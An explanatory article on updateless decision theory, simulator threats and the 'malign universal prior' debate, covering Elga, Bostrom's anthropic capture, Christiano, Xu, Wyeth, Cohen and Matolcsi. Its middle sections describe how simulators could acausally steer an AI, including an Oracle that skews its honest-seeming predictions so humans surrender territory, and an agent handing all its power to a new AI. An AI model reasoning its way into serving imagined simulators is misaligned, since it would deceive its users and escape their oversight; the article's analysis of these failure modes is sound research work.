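# Updateless decision theory and refusal to be influenced by simulator threats

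## What are simulator threats, and what is an updateless agent?

A simulator threat is an attempt to influence a reasoner by running copies of it and punishing those that don't do what the simulator wants. The reasoner cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it may obey even if the simulator cannot reach the original. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. It has been discussed mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and in a smaller number of papers by philosophers and AI researchers. One proposed protection is to be an *updateless* agent, which decides in advance how it will respond to every possible observation and keeps to that plan whatever it observes.

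Suppose an agent in the base world, where it exists without being simulated, controls resources that a simulator elsewhere wants it to spend in a particular way. The simulator runs 999 copies of the agent, each with the same memories and observations, and rewards or punishes each copy according to what it does. The simulator can't reward or punish the original, and it gains nothing from what the copies spend inside the simulations. The copies are useful to it only because the original reasons exactly as they do and will therefore make the same decision.

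The simulator can threaten the copies, bribe them, or fabricate what they see. A threat here is a conditional harm that the simulator would not inflict if it expected no compliance, because punishing a copy uses computation and benefits the simulator only through its effect on the original's choice. A bribe is a conditional benefit for complying. The simulator can fabricate everything a copy experiences, including test results, messages and the apparent laws of physics. It can't control what the original sees, but it can change what the original can safely conclude, because the original must consider that a simulator may have produced what it saw and that what happens next will then follow the simulator's plan.

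*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes a very similar case. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. It says that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, they will treat him well; otherwise they will torture him. The puzzle is whether Dr. Evil should surrender, even though the Force can't reach him.

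### How sure should the agent be that it is a copy?

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account. Its *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards, using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how probable the hypothesis made the observation, then divides by how probable the observation was overall. In the case of the 999 copies, the simulator matched the copies' observations to the original's, so all thousand instances were bound to see the same evidence, and updating on it can't favour any of them. The remaining uncertainty is *self-locating*, meaning that the agent could know every fact about what exists and still not know which instance it is.

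Elga holds that instances in indistinguishable states within one possible world deserve equal credence (a possible world is a complete way everything could be, simulations included). In his argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. On waking, Al should put the probability of heads at 10%, and he should keep it there if he learns that he is Al. Suppose he instead learns that either he is Al and the coin fell heads, or he is the duplicate and it fell tails. Elga argues that the probability of heads should still be 10%, because Al would know just as much about the coin if the researchers had let only one man wake, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails, and whoever woke would have learned nothing new about the toss. But heads can stay at 10% in both cases only if "I am Al and it fell tails"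 is exactly as probable as "I am the duplicate and it fell tails". A similar step shows that being Al and being the duplicate are also equally probable if the coin fell heads.

Spread equal credence over a thousand instances and each gets 0.1%, which leaves 99.9% for being one of the copies.

Elga concedes that the odd conditional is the controversial step, and someone not already sympathetic to equal weighting can reject it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the principle confuses uncertainty with risk, treating ignorance as though it came with known odds, and that such principles lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

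The principle divides credence only among instances within a single possible world, and does not determine how probable that world is. Elga rejects the stronger claim that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence. He considers it absurd because everyone would then have to take being a brain in a vat as seriously as ordinary life. The 99.9% credence in being a copy therefore applies only to an agent already convinced that the copies exist. If the agent, after weighing everything it has seen, gives a 1% chance to the simulator having run any copies, its credence in being a copy is just under 1%.

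### From belief to obedience

To get from beliefs to a choice, decision theorists give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the agent loses 10 units by complying, whether it is the original or a copy, and the simulator takes 100 units from any copy that refuses. An agent 99.9% sure of being a copy expects to lose 99.9 by refusing and 10 by complying, so it complies. With only one copy, as in Dr. Evil's case, it would still expect to lose 50 by refusing. The simulator therefore hardly needs the other 998 copies at these stakes, but they become useful if complying makes the agent lose more or the punishment is milder.

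Elga concludes, uneasily, that Dr. Evil ought to surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. The fate of the Earth would then depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

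The two standard theories of choice recommend complying here, at least for an agent that cares only about what happens to itself. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent picks the action with the best effects and holds fixed whatever the action does not cause. That includes the other instances' choices, so the agent considers only what will happen to itself. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken, given everything that action is evidence of. If the agent complies, that is strong evidence that the other 999 instances are complying too, because they all reason alike.

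This kind of influence is called *anthropic capture*, and it began as a safety proposal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for a way humans might restrain an AI. If the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, it has a reason to behave as its simulators would like. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists anthropic capture among methods for limiting what an AI can do, along with boxing, which reduces contact between the AI and the outside world, and incentive methods, which make it in the AI's interest to cooperate. Rolf Nelson had proposed a similar scheme in 2007. The simulators don't have to be human or share any human goals for the mechanism to work.

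### Choosing a policy instead of an action

So far the agent has been *updateful*. It observes something, call it *x*, revises its probabilities on *x*, and takes the action *a* that looks best by the revised figures:

$$a^{*}(x)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}P(w\mid x)\,U(w,a)$$

Here *w* runs over the possible worlds, *P* is the agent's probability and *U* its utility. An updateless agent skips the revision. It compares whole *policies*, where a policy π fixes an action for every observation the agent might ever make, and it compares them by the prior:

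$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{w}P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

The term *U*(*w*, π) stands for how well world *w* turns out if every instance of the agent in it follows π.

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov (2009), gives the standard example of a case where the two rules lead to different choices. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega asks for the money. An updateful agent now gives heads a probability of zero, sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless agent evaluates policies using the prior, so it values a policy of paying at half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing at nothing. It pays, knowing that it will get nothing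 back. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse when Omega asks, although the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand.

One reader of Nesov's post proposed No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the prior chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so the updateless agent should pay only if *p* is below about a third. Other readers thought No-mega far too improbable to matter. They may be right, but that is a judgement about the prior probabilities, which are the only ones the updateless agent uses to decide.

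An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, since a policy can assign a different action to each observation. Wei Dai, who devised the theory, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where an algorithm has to state, before each draw, the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best average score starts at 50% and moves to four ninths after a red ball is drawn, as a Bayesian's estimates would. The agent acts as if it had learned from its observations when doing so gives better expected results according to its prior.

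An updateless agent with copies does not ask which instance it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a LessWrong post, summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once." The agent compares a history in which all thousand instances comply with one in which all thousand refuse, without using the 99.9% figure. What happens to the copies still affects the calculation through *U*, but the formula leaves open how much it counts. If the agent cares about each copy as much as about the original, and the simulator will always carry out its threat to punish copies that refuse, then refusing loses 999 × 100 units and complying loses 1,000 × 10. In that case, the updateless agent gives in as readily as the updateful one. An updateless agent therefore refuses threats only when refusal is the better policy by its prior and its utilities.

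### Where the theory came from

The rule comes from Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates the post to 13 August, five months after Nesov's puzzle. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and to a string containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has preferences about how a list of programs unfold, and any of these programs might be the whole physical universe. It finds where the programs run it on the string it has received, works out how they would unfold under each output it could give, and returns the output whose consequences it prefers. It never revises any probabilities. Programs that don't run the algorithm on that string, and don't depend on its output in some other way, unfold the same whatever it returns, so they don't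 affect its choice. The algorithm works out the consequences using a "mathematical intuition subroutine", Dai's placeholder for a solution to the unsolved problem of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics.

Wei Dai's original algorithm, which was not yet called "updateless decision theory", chose an output for the particular input it received. In February 2010, Dai changed it to choose a policy, which is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes this version. Before receiving any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping and selects the best one. When an input arrives, it only has to look up the output in that mapping.

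*Functional decision theory* is the theory closest to updateless decision theory, and people often use the two names almost interchangeably. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, list Dai among the forerunners. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, taking into account every place where that function is computed. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum without any signal between them, and an agent and its copy make the same decision for the same reason. In the paper's equations, the agent chooses an action for the current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which it chooses a policy, but the difference does not affect the problems they discuss.

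*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) splits functional decision theory into two components, updatelessness and a logical notion of cause, on which changing a function's output changes the output of every copy of it. The components are separable, so causal and evidential decision theory have updateless versions too. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to compare Dai's theory with functional decision theory because neither has a formal definition, though both seem meant to use the same kind of dependence. No one yet knows how an agent could learn from evidence what depends logically on its decision, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

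Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe updateless decision theory more simply, as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. They think this offers some defence against manipulation. Someone who can predict an agent may steer it by choosing what to tell it, but the agent can choose its pattern of responses to its own advantage. The weakness, they say, is that the advice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, and a real agent, much smaller than the world it lives in, will keep encountering possibilities its prior left out.

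Theorists often get round this by assuming a prior that includes every computable hypothesis. The *universal prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior, is the probability distribution over the outputs of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, when coin flips supply the program. A particular program *n* bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts out about a thousand times less probable. No actual machine can compute the universal prior, but it serves as a model of an ideal learner that gives every computable hypothesis some chance and favours the simple ones. Some of those hypotheses describe universes with simulators in them. Several writers have therefore argued that the universal prior is *malign*, meaning that it gives substantial weight to hypotheses whose predictions are chosen by agents with their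 own aims.

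## How could a simulator influence an agent it never meets?

The simulator never sends the original a message, so it can influence the original only through the original's own reasoning. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's page on the reference site Arbital, describes how an AI's own reasoning could lead it to obey.

The AI considers what minds may exist far away, some far more capable than itself. It reasons that some of these minds would care what happens in its part of the universe and could gain by running copies of AIs like it, so it expects them to have run a great many. Because it can't tell itself apart from the copies, it concludes that its camera images and keystrokes most likely come from a simulation. From then on, its best guess about its surroundings is whatever it thinks the simulators would have put there, and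 it acts on what it thinks they want.

The AI could go through all these steps even if no simulator existed, so it is unclear why a simulator would bother to run copies. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the simulator's decision theory. *Logical decision theories*, the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, let an agent consider how its decision affects other agents' predictions of it. If the AI predicts well, it will believe the copies exist only if the simulator is an agent that would run them. The simulator therefore runs them to be that kind of agent. This is acausal influence, which works through one agent's model of another, without any signal between them.

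The simulator would prefer to make the AI believe in copies that were never run. A commenter on the page argues that this bluff would fail against an AI with a good enough model of the simulator, and that the simulator would then run the copies for real. Simulating an AI that has not yet become very powerful takes extremely little computation. By doing so, the simulator might gain control of the original AI's future light cone, which is everything a signal from the original could ever reach.

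A simulator can sometimes influence an AI without threatening it. Suppose the designers built the AI to do what its programmers really want, and left it to work out from its observations who they are and what they want. A simulator can give its simulated copies of the AI fake programmers who want what the simulator wants. If the AI thinks it is probably a copy, it will do what the fake programmers want.

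Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default against an AI that meets three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, using naturalized induction or something similar. Naturalized induction treats the reasoner as a part of the physical world it is reasoning about.
2. The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in its future light cone.
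3. The AI's preferences depend on its beliefs about its environment, so that someone who changes the beliefs can change what it tries to do.

Commenters on the page disagree about how much damage would follow. One says that an AI 99.999% sure of being in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes before it gave up the idea. The commenter considers this a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly predicted a simulation a hundred times should generalize from those errors. Another asks whether the belief is a mistake at all. If distant superintelligences really are running a million copies of the AI, it is right to think it is probably a copy, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one.

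### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Yudkowsky's first condition suggests that an AI might be safe if it didn't think of itself as part of the physical world. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an argument about the universal prior that suggests otherwise. This prior favours short programs however long they take to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years outweighs a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

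Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and uses an invented programming language to show that the shortest program for a task may do it indirectly. Its programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quoted text, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and add a command to run it. If the language had safety features that Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

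Suppose an AI has recorded a long string of bits from a camera and uses the universal prior to predict the next ones. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program must also specify where and when to find the camera and how the camera turns light into bits.

A rival program simulates another universe with simple laws, where intelligent life appears and spreads. Some of the inhabitants realise that a short program could generate their universe, and that what they do therefore affects the universal prior. They look for universes where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person has. They then write the same data somewhere in their own universe where a short program would read it. As long as they copy it accurately, the rival program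 fits the camera's record as well as the correct one does. When the decision comes, they write whatever continuation will push it the way they want.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the lie into it. The program contains the physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, and the inhabitants of the simulated world come up with the plan to lie themselves.

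Xu also estimates the length of such a program, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule specifying which cell to read and how often. The total is about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Xu thinks the observations of someone making an important decision with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits them has to be long anyway. The 8 bytes are a guess, because no one has found a Game of Life pattern that produces intelligent life.

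The inhabitants can also be selective, since they only need to predict well where someone is using a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. On these guesses, concentrating on those cases multiplies the inhabitants' weight there by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

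### How long is each program?

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, at first rejected Christiano's argument and later came to take it more seriously. Wyeth explains why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), which quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Dai assumes for simplicity that the base world and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they started. Write *K*(*x*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length when *y* is already given. The shortest program for the original's observations then has length

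$$K(\text{physics})+K(\text{start}_{\text{base}}\mid\text{physics})+K(\text{pointer to the real planet}\mid\ldots)$$

and the shortest program for a copy's observations has length

$$K(\text{physics})+K(\text{start}_{\text{sim}}\mid\text{physics})+K(\text{pointer to the simulation}\mid\ldots)$$

The pointer is the part of the program that locates the observer in the universe. The simulators' computers and plans add no bits of their own, because they develop when the program runs the physics forward from the starting conditions. The first term is the same in both sums, so only the starting conditions and the pointers matter. Each bit of difference between the sums changes the relative weight by a factor of two.

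Dai thinks the two lengths would be nearly equal, and assumes the simulators have the resources to run a trillion simulations. If each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, together they far outweigh it. Dai also has to assume that civilisations at the base world's stage of development fairly often go on to run such simulations.

The factor of a trillion is doubtful. A pointer that picks out one simulation among a trillion needs about 40 extra bits, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion, and those bits divide the simulation's weight by a trillion. All the simulations together then weigh about as much as one would have weighed alone. A commenter on Wyeth's post also denies that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight of running one. Running more simulations could still help by filling a larger share of the simulators' universe, because a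 short, crude pointer would then be more likely to land on one.

Wyeth reduces the comparison to whether it takes more bits to describe the simulators' physics or to point to our planet and the predictor on it.

### A prior that doesn't assume it is running on a computer

The universal prior does not assume, as people do, that anything reasoning about our universe is also part of it, such as a brain or a computer. It gives no more weight to data from a robot's camera than to data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A hypothesis that describes our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of something that thinks.

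The simulators' hypothesis needs far fewer bits for this, because simulators copy only agents whose decisions matter. Suppose that only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the places a program could read from belonged to a thinking observer. A hypothesis that considered only thinking observers would then save 100 bits, and the simulators' hypothesis would be shorter overall if their physics and starting conditions took fewer than 100 bits to describe. Wyeth doesn't know whether the actual saving is larger than the actual description. But since intelligent life has spread throughout the simulators' universe, intelligence should be easy to specify there, and Wyeth concludes that the honest hypothesis can't be much longer than the simulators' one.

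AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions, has the same blind spot. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the gap formally. AIXI considers only the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that never fall and that approach the true value. No program can do this for AIXI itself, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI agent. Mathematical guarantees that assume the agent considers the true environment don't apply in those environments.

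This blind spot changed Wyeth's mind. Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gave simulators a lot of weight, we should too, and it would be wrong to call the result an attack. But if some of that weight comes from a flaw in the prior, simulators can exploit the flaw. Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to an argument for the existence of God, summarized as "I think, therefore God exists." The argument is that it would be surprising to find yourself a thinking being instead of a rock, unless a thinking being had made the universe and taken an interest in you, so you should work out what that being wants. Most people would not change their behaviour because of this argument, but a reasoner using the universal prior really would find it surprising to be a thinking thing, and so would take the argument more seriously.

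### Why causal decision theory doesn't help

One commenter on Wyeth's post argues that a simulator can acausally influence a causal decision theorist, even though a causal decision theorist never tries to influence anyone that way. The commenter calls it an enormous misconception that such an agent would ignore a simulator it can't affect. Like the agent with 999 copies, a causal decision theorist obeys because it thinks it is probably a copy and that obeying will cause something good to happen to it. Only the simulator has to reason acausally. It runs copies because it expects the original to think this way.

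The agent's decision theory makes it an easier target. The agent treats the simulator's choices as fixed when it decides, so it can't consider that the simulator might have had no reason to run the copies if the agent were known to refuse.

Another participant in the thread replies that experience should correct the agent as soon as a prediction of the simulation hypothesis fails, for instance when a promised reward doesn't arrive. Threats could stay believable for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment would have come. The first commenter answers that one mistake may be enough. The simulator could ask the agent to build a new AI and hand over all its power before it receives the reward. The agent's earlier observations wouldn't have helped, because the copies saw the same things.

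### What the simulators would need

Wyeth lists several conditions that the simulators' universe must meet for the argument to work. It has to be simple, or its program will be too long. Intelligent life has to evolve there, because a program with a description of intelligence written into it could use the same description to find the real predictor directly. Life probably also has to evolve fairly quickly, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They also need a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes who want different things.

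The base world must also be one that a program can generate, preferably a short program, because the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include a world that needs a long one. The reasoner in that world must be able to work out roughly what the simulators want, or it won't know how to obey them.

Xu's post responds to two of these difficulties. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so "start reading at time *N*" need not take many more bits than "start reading at time zero". On coordination, if a hundred civilisations with equal influence wanted different things, each could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise do nothing. Each would then expect to get a hundredth of the resources, which might still be worthwhile. Wyeth is less sure that they could arrange this, because no civilisation in a computable universe can consult the universal prior directly to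 find out who else is trying to influence it.

Even if the simulators' universe meets every demand, Wyeth thinks it would start with no great advantage and lose weight over time. The simulators intervene at pivotal moments, and a program has to specify which moment. Fewer than 2ⁿ moments can have descriptions shorter than *n* bits, so moments that are easy to specify become rarer as history goes on. A reasoner that has passed many of them without interference should eventually conclude that no one will interfere. But the descriptions lengthen very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that fear of simulators could affect decisions for many years. Dai adds that the simulators could shut down each simulation some time after intervening and reuse the computing power for a new one, which would match the base world's history up to the present. There would then always be copies that had not yet seen interference.

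A reasoner using the universal prior can make only a limited amount of error in total, but this limit doesn't help much either. A commenter on the post points out that agents inside a hypothesis can stay well within the limit by predicting almost everything correctly and saving their few false predictions for the moments that matter most.

### Can the simulators find out what the reasoner will do?

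The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised an objection in 2024 about computing power. The simulators live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can at most study someone who uses a computable approximation. If that approximation also runs the simulators' program, then their simulation of the reasoner contains a simulation of themselves, which contains another simulation of the reasoner, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, because it has to simulate irrelevant galaxies too. By the time the simulators see which of their actions the reasoner reads, that action is far in their past and they can no longer change it.

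nostalgebraist also argues that anyone who wanted a practical approximation of the universal prior would choose one that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before making its first prediction is very slow. In this view, the simulators can influence the universal prior but can't predict how anyone would use it. They could predict how people would use a faster method, but their program would have little weight in it.

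A commenter replied that an agent can often steer a process without simulating it. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess what will win the government's trust and where the other nine are weak without simulating any of them. Chess programs also get good results by looking a few moves ahead and treating later moves as random, although a complete analysis would have to follow each player's reasoning about the other without end.

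In reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that a small approximation error sometimes changes the whole result. Air moving over a wing behaves almost as if it had no viscosity, but a calculation that leaves viscosity out misses the thin layer of slow air at the surface and so gets the forces on the wing wrong. The commenter agreed this was the crux and thought the universal prior probably wasn't such a case, but wasn't very confident. Neither had a mathematical model that could settle it.

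### Can the simulators control what the program outputs?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen objected to a different step. In Cohen's version of the prior, each hypothesis is a Turing machine that does its calculations on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can't read. The simulators live on the work tapes and can't work out what the machine is writing from anything they observe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0 there and is otherwise identical. The simulators can infer only that if someone is still running their machine, its output must have matched that person's data so far. Cohen thinks this gives them a reason to carry on as normal, since interfering might end the simulation they live in.

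Christiano replied that the simulators don't need to know how the output works. They can act on many guesses at once, for example by writing the data into high-energy physics experiments, huge structures and vast numbers of cameras. If a machine reads their signal the wrong way round, its output won't match the data, and it drops out of consideration. The simulators' influence depends on how much weight remains with the machines that read the signal correctly, compared with those that read the real camera. Nobody designed the real camera to be easy for a short program to find, so Christiano expects the simulators to do much better.

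Cohen then estimated each step in bits. A universe where agents emerge would take 18 bits, and a machine that writes nothing before they are ready would take another 18. It would take 40 bits for the agents to guess correctly which output they control, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data from other universes, and 5 for the final lie, which makes 96 in all. Cohen compared this with a rival program that searches directly for data that matter to decision makers and reproduces them, with no inhabitants who could lie, and put that program at 30 bits. The gap of 66 bits would make the simulators' hypothesis less probable by a factor of about 10²⁰. During the exchange Cohen lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. The estimates are very uncertain, and Cohen's own range for the 40-bit step was 18 to 150.

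Christiano thought the comparison strongly favoured the opposite conclusion, because it should be easier to specify something that a civilisation can control than to specify "data that matter to a decision maker". No one can calculate these lengths, so both positions rest on intuition. Christiano was less certain that any advanced civilisation would want to do this. It would have a reason to only if its choices were connected in the right way to the reasoner's predictions about them, a requirement close to Yudkowsky's second condition.

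### Does the attack matter in practice?

Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question is more than academic. Any robot we could build would have to approximate the prior, and Christiano's argument may or may not apply to the approximation. One commenter expects the first superintelligent AIs to reason loosely, as people do, and to ignore simulators for the same reasons. That prediction is about how engineers will build AI systems, so the argument could still hold for an ideal reasoner. David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the universal prior is only one case of a simpler argument.

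The debate has slowed since then. In early 2026, the newest of the ten posts indexed on LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page was Wyeth's from April 2025. A later post, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025; SI is Solomonoff induction), mentions malign priors only briefly but bears on Dai's comparison. It is about whether conscious experience depends on physical processes or on computations. It divides a model of the world into the laws of physics, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a "bridge" that converts the physical state of that region into observations. According to the argument it examines, a bridge to a computation takes more bits than a bridge to a physical process, because it has to describe logic gates, machine code and every other layer between the hardware and the program. The post's author suspects that a short general definition of computation exists, but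 knows of no one who has found it.

If the argument is right, a copy that runs as software on the simulators' computers is harder to point to than Dai's comparison suggests. Dai avoids this problem by making each simulation a full-scale physical reconstruction of the original's planet, with hidden nanobots to alter crucial events, but each one would need a planet's worth of matter. The simulators in Christiano's argument can avoid the problem with fewer resources by calculating the data on a computer and then writing them out in a simple physical form.

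## Why might an agent act as if it were outside the simulation?

An agent can believe that it is almost certainly a copy and still choose as the original should, because the choice may matter far more in the base world. If it hands over power there, it could lose everything it might have done with a planet or a galaxy. Much less may depend on what a copy does in a simulation that the simulator will switch off next week. In *stake weighting*, the agent multiplies the probability of each situation it might be in by how much its choice matters there, then compares the results.

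Suppose again that a simulator runs 999 copies of an agent. Every instance must either keep control of its resources or hand them to an AI that serves the simulator. Keeping control is worth 100 if the agent is the original and 0 if it is a copy. Handing the resources over is worth 0 to the original, but the simulator gives a reward of 1 to each copy that does so. An agent that cares only about what its own instance receives will hand them over, since it is 99.9% sure of being a copy.

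Now suppose the agent cares about its effects on the world as a whole. A simulated reward, perhaps a few pleasant hours for one copy, might then be worth only 0.001. In that case the agent keeps control, although it is still 99.9% sure that it is a copy.

| What the agent adds up | Keep control | Hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to its own instance | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 |
| Effect on the world, for one instance | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 |
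| Effect on the world, for a whole policy | 1 × 100 = 100 | 999 × 0.001 = 0.999 |

The last row shows the updateless agent's calculation. Its totals are a thousand times those in the row above, so the ratio between the options is the same and the agent makes the same choice. The low value of the simulated rewards protects the agent here, and choosing a policy in advance adds no further protection.

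Large enough rewards reverse the result for both kinds of agent. If each simulated reward is really worth *v*, the updateless agent hands over when 999*v* is more than 100, and the updateful agent when 0.999*v* is more than 0.1. Both conditions hold when *v* is above about 0.1. The simulator could also reverse the result by leaving the rewards at 0.001 and running more than 100,000 copies.

### When the probability of being a copy hardly matters

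A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post about the universal prior agreed that an updateless agent would behave as if it were outside the simulation, because its instances outside have much more influence on the universe. The commenter added that an agent doesn't need to be fully updateless to do this. If simulation hypotheses have much lower *utility variance* than ordinary ones, meaning roughly that the outcome depends much less on what the agent does, the ordinary hypotheses will determine the agent's choice even though they are less probable.

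A hypothesis can't affect a choice if every option turns out equally well under it. If the simulator gave every copy an extra 50 units whatever the copy did, the expected utility of both options would rise by 49.95, and the gap between them would stay the same.

The remark's weakness is that simulators want the variance to be high, because a threat or bribe is meant to make a copy's choice matter to it. The remark therefore relies on a guess about how much simulators can make depend on that choice. It also assumes that the agent already knows its utility function, and the commenter thought the attack would still work on an AI that had to learn one.

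### Betting as if in base reality

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, turns stake weighting into a general rule for decisions. The post begins with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes honest predictions. In the story, humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands, and asks the Oracle how likely the president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

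By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the Oracle concludes, like the AI on Yudkowsky's Arbital page, that it is probably a copy in a low-compute simulation that contains only the Oracle and its observations. It also thinks that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. It therefore expects to see an approving president if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. It reports these predictions, and the humans give up their territory.

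The problem arises partly because the Oracle and the humans disagree about what exists. A poor farmer on the border could argue that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle, but the Oracle doesn't believe the farmer exists. Making the Oracle treat the humans as real wouldn't help much, since simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with the gain from shaping the future of a universe.

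Matolcsi attributes more of the problem to the question. The humans asked for a probability when they cared about probability multiplied by importance, and the border matters vastly more in base reality than in a small simulation. Others have proposed building this weighting into the predictor.

The rule also covers personal decisions. While writing the post, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the simulators would soon end the simulation, perhaps after writing "Thanks for your work" across the sky. Matolcsi still wouldn't take a $100 bet on seeing the message. The money would be worthless in a simulation about to end, worth little in a small simulation, worth more in a simulation of the whole Earth, and worth most in base reality. Every decision is a kind of bet, so Matolcsi acts as if in base reality, while giving a little weight to simulations whose results influence the simulators.

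One commenter objected that the agent still needs a prior over possible worlds to work out what its actions achieve in them. Matolcsi agrees that some prior is necessary, but thinks expected values are harder to manipulate than probabilities. A simulator can make an agent think it is probably a copy by running many tiny simulations, but an agent that doesn't care what happens in tiny simulations has no reason to change its behaviour. Matolcsi thinks the agent should be influenced if the simulator offers a large simulated world or something valuable in the simulator's own universe, and calls such an offer "a fair deal".

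Another commenter argued that the simulation hypotheses cancel out, because an agent has no idea what simulators want, and for every reason to please one there is an equally good reason to do the opposite. Matolcsi replied that an agent could suit all possible simulators by ceding power to an AI that would work out what they probably want and then serve those values. They would prefer this to being ignored, so the hypotheses would not fully cancel out.

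### Whose rewards does the agent count?

The example of the 999 copies shows that an agent's choice can depend on whether it cares only about itself. Armstrong (2017) studies this dependence formally in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Anthropic decision theory is a version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems about copies. An agent using this theory considers only its utilities, the probability an outsider would give each possible world, and what it knows about how its decision is linked to those of other instances.

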